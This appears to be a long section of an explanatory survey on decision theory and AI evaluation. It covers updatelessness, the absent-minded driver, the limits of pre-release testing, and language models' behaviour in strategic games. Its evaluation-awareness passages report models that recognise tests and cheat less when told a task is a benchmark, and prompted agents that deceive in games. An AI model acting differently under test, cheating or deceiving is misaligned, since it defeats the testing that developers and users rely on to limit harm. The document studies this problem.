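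On this view, the best policy is to pay Omega, but the best action on tails is to keep the $100. Similarly, the best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is empty, but the best action at that point is to take it. These claims are consistent with each other and with the calculations, but the agent still has to decide whether to pay. If someone deciding what to do is asking which action is best, as MacAskill's view suggests, the answer is to keep the money, and an agent with the best possible character will sometimes act wrongly.

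Demski rejects this reconciliation, which treats every choice as a separate request for advice, defined by what the agent now believes and what it can do. Demski thinks of decision theory as designing a procedure for making decisions. On this view, a decision problem is a function that takes in a procedure and returns what happens. The result can depend on what the procedure would do in several situations, including some that never arise, as when the predictor checks what the agent would do on seeing an empty box.

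This definition lets us test whether a procedure fits the problem as described. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when agents use that procedure, and thinks it unfair to criticise a procedure for its answer to an uncalibrated problem. In Demski's example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often although smoking is harmless. If everyone follows causal theory, everyone smokes, and smoking is no longer a sign of the gene. The statistics in the description are then false for these agents, so the problem is uncalibrated for causal theory. Similarly, if the predictor is perfect, an agent that would leave the small box never faces an empty large one, so the fact that it would get nothing in that situation is no objection to its policy.

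Demski then scores each procedure by its average result, and UDT does best in both problems. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often rank decision theories without defining good performance, and similarly suggests measuring a theory by what would happen if a whole population had to follow it. A population that always paid Omega would gain $4,950 per person.

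MacAskill can accept all of this as an answer to the question about policies. Demski acknowledges that the result depends on judging agents by their average performance and on one definition of calibration. A stricter definition requires the agent to know that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination, and favours agents that update on what they see.

Demski's other argument more directly challenges the idea of two separate questions. An agent is a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, so good advice should not set those decisions against one another. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays either way always gains $9,900. But the prize on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails, and vice versa. An agent that considers only the effects of each payment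 is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with itself, so it refuses whichever way the coin lands and gets nothing.

This argument is persuasive there, and also in the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, where leaving the small box never costs anyone anything. It is weaker in Nesov's original problem, because half the agents who would pay lose $100 and get nothing for it. Demski allows that an agent may refuse if it cares only about the world it is actually in, but has not fully worked out the theory behind this exception.

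### Where does the prior come from?

*Coherent Care* also acknowledges a drawback of UDT. An evidential agent needs to know only what it believes when it chooses, and a causal agent also needs to know what causes what. An updateless agent also needs the beliefs it started with, which the problem does not specify.

A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* shows how much can depend on those beliefs. It introduces a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent keeps using its original p even after it meets Omega, and few people could say what their original p was.

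UDT also recommends paying only if the agent's prior leaves some facts out. Nesov stipulates that the coin was always going to land the way it did, so an agent whose prior included enough physics would have given heads no chance and would keep its $100. UDT doesn't determine how much the agent should know when it chooses its policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski suggests choosing a policy after a small amount of reasoning and letting the policy specify how to use the results of further reasoning, but doubts that this offers the insight one would want from a real solution.

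### Are these cases about commitment?

If the agent could commit before the toss to paying, it should do so under both causal and evidential decision theory. Some people conclude that the two problems are about commitment and that ordinary decision theory needs no change. Nesov's agent learns of the game too late to make a specific commitment, but it could have made a general one long before, to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. It then pays Omega and leaves the small box because it has made itself into an agent that does such things, so this view doesn't require showing that paying is the best action at the time.

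This explains why paying can seem both foolish and admirable, and it gives an agent a reason to change now, before it meets any predictor. But unlike UDT, it gives an agent that never made the commitment no reason to pay. It also works only if the agent can bind itself by deciding to, which Gustafsson doubted in the case of resolute choice.

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* uses a gym membership to show that acting as though one had made a wise commitment can be a mistake. The membership costs $600 and is worth $550, but anyone who registered last year gets $100 off. Registering was clearly a good idea. But someone who can't remember whether she registered, and thinks the chance that she did is p, has an expected gain of 100p − 50 dollars from joining, so she should join only if p is at least a half. The gym's price depends on whether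 she really registered, whereas Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do when asked. An agent that would pay therefore qualifies for the $10,000 even if it never made a commitment.

### Treating the policy as a cause

Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, keeps to ordinary causes but looks for them further back. The value of an action a is

EU(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(policy = πₐ)) u(o)

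where Cr is the agent's degree of belief and πₐ is any policy that includes taking a in the present problem. The term do(…) means that the agent imagines setting its policy from outside and traces the effects. Barnett treats the policy as a physical thing, which for an AI system is its original source code. The code exists before the prediction and causes both the prediction and the action. The proof by Everitt and colleagues that policies add nothing to causal theory does not apply, because it covers interventions only on the agent's future actions.

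In Newcomb's problem, this is enough to recommend taking one box. It also lets the agent with the copied code refuse the blackmailer, without any appeal to what an algorithm might have output. But it does not settle what to do once the agent has seen the coin, because that depends on whether the agent sets aside what it has seen. If it takes tails as given, a policy of paying loses $100. If it treats the coin as still undecided, the same policy has an expected value of $4,950. The empty box raises the same difficulty. If the predictor sometimes errs, an agent that takes the empty box as given should pick up the $1,000, even if it is choosing a policy.

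Barnett recommends setting aside anything the agent has observed since its policy was in place, so the agent pays. A cheat could toss a coin repeatedly until it landed tails and then ask for money, but Barnett replies that this would be a different problem, in which the best policy is to refuse. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in the original problem, and relies on a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who cannot lie convincingly has broken down in the desert and promises a stranger a reward for taking him home. If the driver is going to reconsider once he gets home, he will see no reason to pay, so the stranger won't believe him and will leave him in the desert.

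The driver's case is closer to the transparent boxes under the full-box rule, where an agent gives up $1,000 after finding $1 million. The driver has already been rescued when he pays, and he would not have been rescued if he were the kind of person who refuses to pay. The agent that pays Omega on tails never receives anything, so someone could keep the promise to the stranger and still refuse to pay Omega.

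## The forgetful driver and the AI system that cannot recognise a test

Omega's prediction linked what an agent would do on tails to what it received on heads. Two choices can also be linked without a predictor if the agent cannot tell them apart, because whatever it decides to do in one, it will also do in the other.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

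Nearly every agent so far has had perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it knew or did earlier in the problem. The driver has a kind of imperfect recall that Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. He can face the same choice twice in one trip without knowing whether it is the first or second time.

He can't plan to drive on at the first exit and leave at the second, because he won't know which is which. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

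4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit would earn him 1.25 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein show that for an expected utility maximiser, randomising can beat every fixed plan only in problems with this kind of absentmindedness.

### Reconsidering at the exit

The driver sets off, planning to drive on with probability 2/3, and reaches an exit. Over many trips with this plan, he would reach the second exit twice for every three times he reached the first. So it seems reasonable for him to assign probability 3/5 to being at the first exit.

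Suppose he now chooses p afresh, for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Overall it is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan, so he would switch to 1/3. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit. If he makes this switch on every trip, he will average only 1, no more than if he always drove on.

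The calculation is inconsistent because the figure of 3/5 is right for someone who drove on with probability 2/3 at the first exit, but if the argument for switching convinces him now, it would also have convinced him there. With p = 1/3, he would be at the first exit with probability 3/4, and the same calculation would then recommend p = 1/2. If he keeps correcting his belief and recalculating, he approaches p = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein identify as the only plan he would not want to revise in this way. In advance, that plan is worth only about 1.19, less than 4/3.

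### Choosing for one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver can choose only what to do there. He can't also choose what he does at the other exit, so he should treat that as fixed. Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit:

- Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Driving on now is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

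If the driver expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, he has nothing to gain by changing his plan. If he expected a higher probability, he would do better to leave now, and if he expected a lower one, he would do better to drive on. So 2/3 is the only probability he can expect of himself without having a reason to depart from it. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses the same approach in a model of bargaining.

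Piccione and Rubinstein, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), accept that this assumption is plausible but not that it is the only reasonable one. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he may soon face an identical choice. In one of their variants, a computer program chooses for him. At each exit he can let it run, or replace it with one that uses a different probability from then on. If the program uses 2/3 and he believes he would have let it run at any earlier exit, replacing it with one that uses 1/3 appears to raise his payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Replacing the program does give him control over a later exit, but the mismatch remains, because a driver who is disposed to replace it would have done so at the first exit.

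In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) raises a different difficulty. If leaving and driving on are both worth 1.6, the driver has no particular reason to leave with probability 1/3 and drive on with probability 2/3. But the two options are worth the same only if he is confident that he would use those probabilities at the other exit.

The approach also gives no answer if he cannot randomise. If he expects always to drive on, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. If he expects always to leave, he must be at the first exit, and driving on is worth 4. In both cases he does better by departing from the plan he expects to follow, although always driving on is clearly better than always leaving.

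A plan that does survive may still not be the best. Suppose someone hides a spare key in the morning, either in the shed or under a flowerpot. By evening she has forgotten where she put it and has time to look in only one place. Finding it under the flowerpot is worth 2 to her, finding it in the shed is worth 1, and not finding it is worth 0. If she expects to look in the shed, she should hide it there, and if she thinks she hid it in the shed, she should look there. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but choosing the flowerpot both times would be worth twice as much. Piccione and Rubinstein give an abstract example of the same problem.

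The forum essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why the driver shouldn't simply work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it, as an updateless agent would. That seems the most practical advice. Piccione and Rubinstein think he should obviously keep to the best plan, and they are puzzled that the reasoning at the exit seems to recommend something else. Aumann and colleagues' method confirms that the best plan is stable, but finding it requires comparing whole plans.

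### Why the trip seems to be worth more at an exit

The driver values his plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, even if he keeps to it. Aumann, Hart and Perry explain this kind of change in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), using a passenger in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits that look alike. At the start, the chance that the car will pass both exits is 1/4. When the passenger reaches an exit, he puts that chance at 1/3, because he may already have passed the first.

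Suppose the driver can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car passes both exits. If he buys it at the start, he loses $5 on average. If he buys it at an exit, he appears to gain $3.33 on average. Both figures are correct. If he buys a ticket at every exit he reaches, he gains $5 per trip on average, because he buys one ticket on trips that end at the first exit and two on all the others, including every trip on which the tickets win. The driver's 1.6 likewise gives double weight to trips on which he reaches both exits. It would be the right figure for pricing bets offered at each exit, but he gets home or reaches the motel only once per trip.

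Schwarz proposes that the driver count trips instead of exits. Under the best plan, he leaves at the first exit on a third of trips and reaches both exits on the other two thirds. If he splits the probability of each longer trip equally between its two exits, his probability of being at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. When Schwarz counts this way throughout the calculation, the value at the exit is again 4p − 3p², and the conflict disappears. The two ways of counting correspond to rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what someone should believe on waking if she may have woken before and forgotten it.

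Piccione and Rubinstein point out that counting trips can lead someone to accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she reaches one exit or two that look alike. If she counts trips, she thinks she is equally likely to be on the short route or the long one. At every exit she would therefore accept a bet that gains her $1.10 on the short route and loses her $1 on the long one. Because she takes the bet twice on the long route, she loses $2 there, and her average loss is 45 cents per trip.

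Choosing a plan may not require knowing which method of counting is right. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) considers causal and evidential decision theory, which differ over whether the agent's present choice should affect what it expects of itself at other points that look the same. In a problem with one agent, the best plan passes the test of single choices under both theories. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs causal theory with counting exits and evidential theory with a version of counting trips, and finds that the two tests always give the same result when there is no absentmindedness.

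### One failure rate for tests and real use

Problems like the driver's can arise without a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members act at different times and follow the same simple instructions. An AI system running as many separate copies is similar, since each copy handles its own task and may have no information about the others.

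Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, apply this structure to the tests a company runs before releasing a system. If the system can't tell a test from real use, it must follow the same policy in both, just as the driver must use the same probability at both exits. Its behaviour in testing is then evidence of how it will behave after release.

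In one of their examples, a company has built a coding assistant and worries that it may write code with security holes, whether through a bug, sabotage or goals that differ from the company's. The company gives it 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it passes them all. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Suppose it fails on each task with probability p, independently of the others. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and if the company releases it, it causes 10,000p failures on average. Before the tests, the expected number of failures in real use is therefore

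10,000p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

The company doesn't know p, but it can look for the value that makes this number largest. A low p causes few failures, while a high p almost guarantees that the system will fail a test:

| Failure rate per task | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Failures if released | Expected failures before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
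| 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 500 | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

The average number of failures is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives 1 − p = 1,000p, so p = 1/1001. In this worst case, the system has a 37% chance of passing and causes about 10 failures if the company releases it. The average is 3.7 failures when we include the 63% of cases in which the company holds the system back, and this is the maximum whatever causes the failures.

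The worst case is roughly 0.37 times the number of uses divided by the number of tests, so ten times as many tests would cut it to about a tenth.

The tests limit the harm better than they identify a bad system. Kovařík and colleagues begin with a simpler argument, in which the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is bad and assumes that a bad one would fail on 1% of tasks. After 1,000 passes, the chance that the system is bad is less than 1 in 20,000. But if a bad system would fail on only 1 task in 1,001, the same record lowers that chance only to about 27%.

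### Before and after the result

The figure of 3.7 applies to the whole plan of testing the system and releasing it only if it passes. Suppose the company has no idea what p is, judges by the worst case, and considers 3.7 failures acceptable. It adopts the plan, and the system passes. If the company now looks only at the release decision, it still can't rule out a system that fails on 90% of tasks and would cause 9,000 failures. Such a system had practically no chance of passing, but a company that judges by the worst case ignores how likely each possibility is. It would therefore refuse to release the system, even though its plan was to release it after a pass.

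The gambler at Ellsberg's urn changed her mind for a similar reason. The likelihood updating that Halpern and Leung recommend solves the problem here too. Under this method, the company weights each value of p by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have passed, which is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest weighted number of failures is then 3.7 again, so the company keeps to its plan.

### What the bound assumes

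The calculation is valid only if the failure rate is the same in tests and in real use. An ordinary bug can make the two rates differ, for example if it affects only a software library released after the tests. If the rate in use could be up to k times the rate in tests, the worst case would also be k times as high.

Failures also have to be independent, and Kovařík and colleagues assume that the system keeps no memory between tasks. If it learned from earlier tasks, its failure rate could change after testing.

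The worst-case figure also assumes that the company notices every failure in the tests. If reviewers catch only half of them, the worst case doubles to 7.4, and if they catch a tenth, it rises to about 37. The tests put no limit on a kind of failure that reviewers cannot detect. Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the model that enough tests can make the harm arbitrarily small.

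Finally, the company has to reject the system after a single failure. This is strict, because the company would have a 63% chance of rejecting a system that failed only by accident, on 1 task in 1,000. But if the company tolerated one failure in the 1,000 tests, the worst case would rise from 3.7 to about 8.4.

The bound is too pessimistic because it assumes that customers complete all 10,000 uses whatever happens. A company that noticed the first failure in real use and withdrew the system at once would suffer at most one failure.

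### How often models recognise evaluations

The bound fails when a system can tell tests from real use, because its failure rate in tests then puts no limit on its failure rate after release. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and several groups measured it in 2026.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 language models whether each record came from an evaluation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at separating the two groups, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect separation. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

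These scores show what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. They also depend on the models answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. The records of real use came from public sources, and a company might make its tests harder to recognise by building them from its own customers' tasks. The choice of records matters a good deal, since which model had produced a record of real use accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the models judged those records.

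Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Anthropic looks for signs that its models recognise a test, both inside the models and in what they write. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in 43% of automated audits, and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

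In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. But if the coding assistant's failure rate were also about five times as high in use as in tests, the worst case would be 18 failures instead of 3.7.

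## Language models judged by strategy, by move and by result

The company with the coding assistant counted only failures. When a language model plays a game, an evaluator can also examine each move, or ask the model for a complete strategy before play begins. The evaluator may judge the same player differently depending on the method. Economists have long compared the last two methods in experiments on people.

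### Asking people for their strategies

*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game in which the first player can settle for 550 points each or let a second player choose between two other divisions. Only 5 of 66 first players let the second player choose. The experimenters asked all 66 second players in advance what they would choose, which economists call the strategy method and which goes back to a 1967 article by Selten. Under the alternative, direct response, people choose only when their turn comes, so the experimenters would have learned what only five second players did.

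Standard game theory predicts the same choices under both methods. Of the 29 comparisons that Brandts and Charness collected, 16 showed no difference, 4 showed a difference and 9 had mixed results. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) also found no significant difference in how often people cooperated.

The methods' results seem to differ most for punishment. In one experiment, players could pay to punish someone who had sent them a misleading message and then acted against their interests. Of those who decided in advance, 28% chose to punish, compared with 56% of those who decided after it had happened. People can also be harsher in their stated strategies than in play. In another experiment, participants submitted a strategy and also made an actual choice. When the experimenters recommended a strategy that never forgives a defection, 8 of 30 choices departed from the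 submitted strategy, mostly because people cooperated where their strategy was to defect. Without the recommendation, only 3 of 31 choices departed from it.

The strategy method is more reliable for comparisons. Brandts and Charness found no case in which a change to the game affected stated strategies but not direct responses.

Chen and Schonger point out in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that the two methods are equivalent in terms of money, but people also care about other things. If a decision about one situation affects how someone feels about another, deciding about both at once changes the game. For example, someone may enjoy declaring that she would reject an insulting offer, even if nobody makes one.

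The form in which people state a strategy can also affect their choices. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. By backward induction, the first player should take at once, but people often pass. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had each participant play six such games in three ways: choosing turn by turn, giving a reduced-form strategy such as "take at my second turn", and giving a full strategy, which included choices that their own earlier moves ruled out. People ended the game later with reduced-form strategies than with turn-by-turn choices. Results with full strategies differed significantly from turn-by-turn play in only one of the six games.

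Hu and colleagues explain this by supposing that some players choose at random and that others take this into account. A player with two turns who chooses at random at each turn takes at the first with probability 1/2. If she instead picks at random from the three reduced-form strategies, the probability falls to 1/3, because only one of them takes at the first turn. Picking from the four full strategies gives 1/2 again, because two of them take at the first turn. An opponent who expects more passing has more reason to pass too.

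### Strategies written as programs

A language model can write its strategy as a computer program, which then plays the game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used this method for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and collected 25 of each kind for each model and style of prompt. The models described the strategies in ordinary prose, GPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

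One reason for this design was that earlier models had often played badly when they chose one move at a time, for example by failing to detect that an opponent was copying their moves. Another was that people can inspect a program before it runs.

The programs mostly behaved as the researchers had requested. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated with one another in nearly every round. Against aggressive programs, they cooperated 37% of the time and the aggressive programs cooperated 26% of the time. In a tournament against 11 programs written by people, both models' cooperative and neutral strategies did well and their aggressive ones did poorly.

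Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. When two tit-for-tat programs meet, each scores 3 a round and never uses its instruction to answer defection with defection. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell them from programs that always cooperate. In some matches, Willis and colleagues gave each move a 10% chance of flipping. In the long run, two tit-for-tat programs would then spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, and each would average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round. An evaluator could predict this lower score by reading the code.

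In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the programs can also read each other's code, which makes new equilibria possible. Suppose a program cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two copies get 3 each, even in a single round. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Like the incumbent's binding threat to fight, the instruction to defect deters switching without being carried out.

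Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand strategies written as code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. But the question covers only one path through each strategy. A program that defects forever after a single defection by its opponent gets the same label as tit-for-tat, and so does one that starts defecting in round 11.

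Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs ten times in a row, reading the opponent's previous program each time. The agents instructed to deceive where it would help made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Being able to read the code probably helped the opponents.

Newer models still write much weaker strategies than human experts do in a complicated game. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra did best, but won only 7% of its games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents during the hour.

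A program always follows the strategy written into it, so running it does not show whether the model that wrote it would make the same moves if it played turn by turn. That may depend on how far ahead the model looks. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, compared different ways for the model Qwen 3.5-27B to choose its moves. One was to predict the opponent's next move and respond to it. This is enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round, such as mutual defection, but it generally cannot sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds. When the model instead inferred the opponent's strategy and compared whole plans for the rest of the game, it could sustain such cooperation.

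### What models announce and what they do

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared what agents promised with what they did next. Copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and sent each other non-binding messages. Each move had a 10% chance of flipping, so a partner could not be sure that a defection was deliberate. The prompts made some agents benevolent, some neutral and some deceptive.

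Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, neutral agents did 1.1% of the time, and deceptive agents did 84% of the time. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried about half a bit of information about the next move, where one bit would settle a choice between two equally likely moves. Deceptive agents' messages carried almost none. The deceptive agents were instructed to mislead, so the 84% figure mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

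A promise about the next move also specifies much less than a strategy does. To infer the agents' strategies, the researchers replayed each game through a library of known strategies to find those that best predicted the agent's intended moves. This method can distinguish two strategies only if the game reaches a situation where they would act differently. Without messages, neutral agents behaved like unforgiving versions of tit-for-tat. With messages, they became more forgiving, and their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%.

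*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the other agents' announcements and then acted. How often a model kept to its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the reward depended on whoever made the least effort, but broke 62% of them in one where somebody had to volunteer. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had stated the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time. An evaluator would therefore have predicted their moves well from the plans but badly from the announcements alone.

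Even an accurate count of broken promises can mislead. In a game where diners split the bill, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements and Llama-4-Maverick 98%. But the GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and each got a payoff of 2, while the Llama agents did the reverse and averaged 2.99.

Asking for a declaration can also change what a model does. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could send one sentence before playing, the rate at which they switched moves between rounds fell from 63.8% to 18.9%.

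### Scoring every decision

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair examine play one decision at a time. They tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo. The models played five small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker and a version of liar's dice. Their four opponents were a rule that always bets, an agent trained by playing against itself, a player following a near-exact equilibrium strategy, and one designed to calculate its best response using Bayes' rule. In two of the games, this last opponent used a fixed policy instead.

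The researchers scored eight properties. Three compare a model with itself: whether renaming the actions changes its moves, whether rescaling the payoffs changes them, and whether it adapts to its opponent. The other five use the equilibrium strategy as a reference. They cover how well the model randomises, whether its stated probabilities are well calibrated, how it plays in positions that equilibrium play almost never reaches, whether its beliefs fit the evidence and its moves fit its beliefs, and whether it seeks useful information.

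Testing three models in five games against four opponents gives 60 settings. In 14 of them, the game states the model faced varied too little to test whether it was responding to them, and in another 8, the reference's preferred move never varied. In 10 of the remaining 38, the model always chose the same move when it had the same legal moves, whatever cards it held. OLMo did this against all four opponents in Kuhn poker, the smallest of the games. It would still have won some hands, because it would sometimes have held the better card.

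These results come from runs in which the models always gave their most likely answer. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, OLMo's moves in Kuhn poker did vary with its cards. Across all the cases they could test, the number in which the move never varied fell from 16 to 5. Whether a model always makes the same move therefore depends on its prompt and settings as well as on the model itself.

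After each move, the researchers asked the model in a separate prompt what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or other hidden information. They compared its answer with the equilibrium posterior, which is the belief Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. They measured the distance between the two beliefs as the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. On average, the models were 0.250 to 0.288 away from the equilibrium posterior. Giving every possibility the same probability would have produced a distance of about 0.35. An agent that never updated its initial belief would have been 0.17 to 0.18 away, closer than any of the models.

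Some of this distance may not be error. Kuhn poker has three cards: a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in 1 and gets a card, and may then bet 1 more. Suppose a model holds the Queen and its opponent bets. An equilibrium player bets a King three times as often as a Jack, so the equilibrium posterior puts the chance of a King at 75%. But if the opponent is the rule that always bets, its bet reveals nothing, and the correct figure is 50%. A model that answered 50% would still score a distance of 0.25, as if it had made an error. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

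They also checked whether each move was a best response to the belief the model stated. In settings where moves mostly varied with the state, Qwen's moves were best responses 19 percentage points more often than expected by chance and Mistral's 17 points more often, while OLMo's were 4 points less often. The belief and move prompts described the opponent differently, so a mismatch does not show that a model ignored its own belief.

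Good players avoid some positions, so games between them provide little evidence about how a model would play there. The researchers therefore opened each hand with scripted moves that led to such a position and had the model play on. They compared its play with a reference strategy that mixed the equilibrium strategy with small trembles. Two games had no useful reference in these positions, which left nine combinations of model and game. The model was clearly closer to the reference than a random player in three combinations, clearly further away in three, and not clearly different in the other three. In liar's dice, the random player's distance from the reference was 0.557, compared with 0.107 for Qwen and 0.860 for OLMo.

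A model can depart from the reference strategy and still lose little value. In ordinary play of Kuhn poker, 80% of the models' moves came within 0.01 of the value of the best available move, but in liar's dice only 56% did.

All three models are small, and none is a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). Kingston and colleagues tested each model with one prompt format and make no claims about language models in general. Larger models might not ignore their cards or fail to update their beliefs in these ways.

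### Lucky results and spoiled moves

Kuhn poker also shows how results can mislead. Suppose an opponent always bets a King and bets a Jack one time in four. A player with the Queen who faces a bet can fold and lose 1, or call, which wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. The opponent has a Jack 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the time, so calling averages 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2, which is worse than folding. But over ten such hands, a player who always calls has a 32% chance of finishing ahead of one who always folds, which happens if the opponent has a Jack at least three times. After 100 hands the chance is about 9%, and after 1,000 it is close to zero.

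A good move can also look bad because of what follows it. Suppose the player with the Queen now acts first, against an opponent who bets any card if she checks (declines to bet), but calls a bet only with a King:

| Plan | Opponent has a Jack | Opponent has a King | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Check, then call | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Check, then fold | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Checking is the right first move because it is part of the best plan. Suppose a model sometimes bets and sometimes checks, but always folds after checking. An evaluator who sorted its hands by first move would find an average result of −0.5 after a bet and −1 after a check, and might conclude that checking was the mistake. If she scored each decision separately, she would find that folding was the mistake.

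The score for checking depends on what the evaluator assumes about later play. Kingston and colleagues score moves as if later play followed the reference strategy, much as possibilists advise Professor Procrastinate as if he would write the review. This method is useful to a developer who can train the model to stop folding, but someone who has to use the model as it is would lose less if it bet.

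### Frontier models at the poker table

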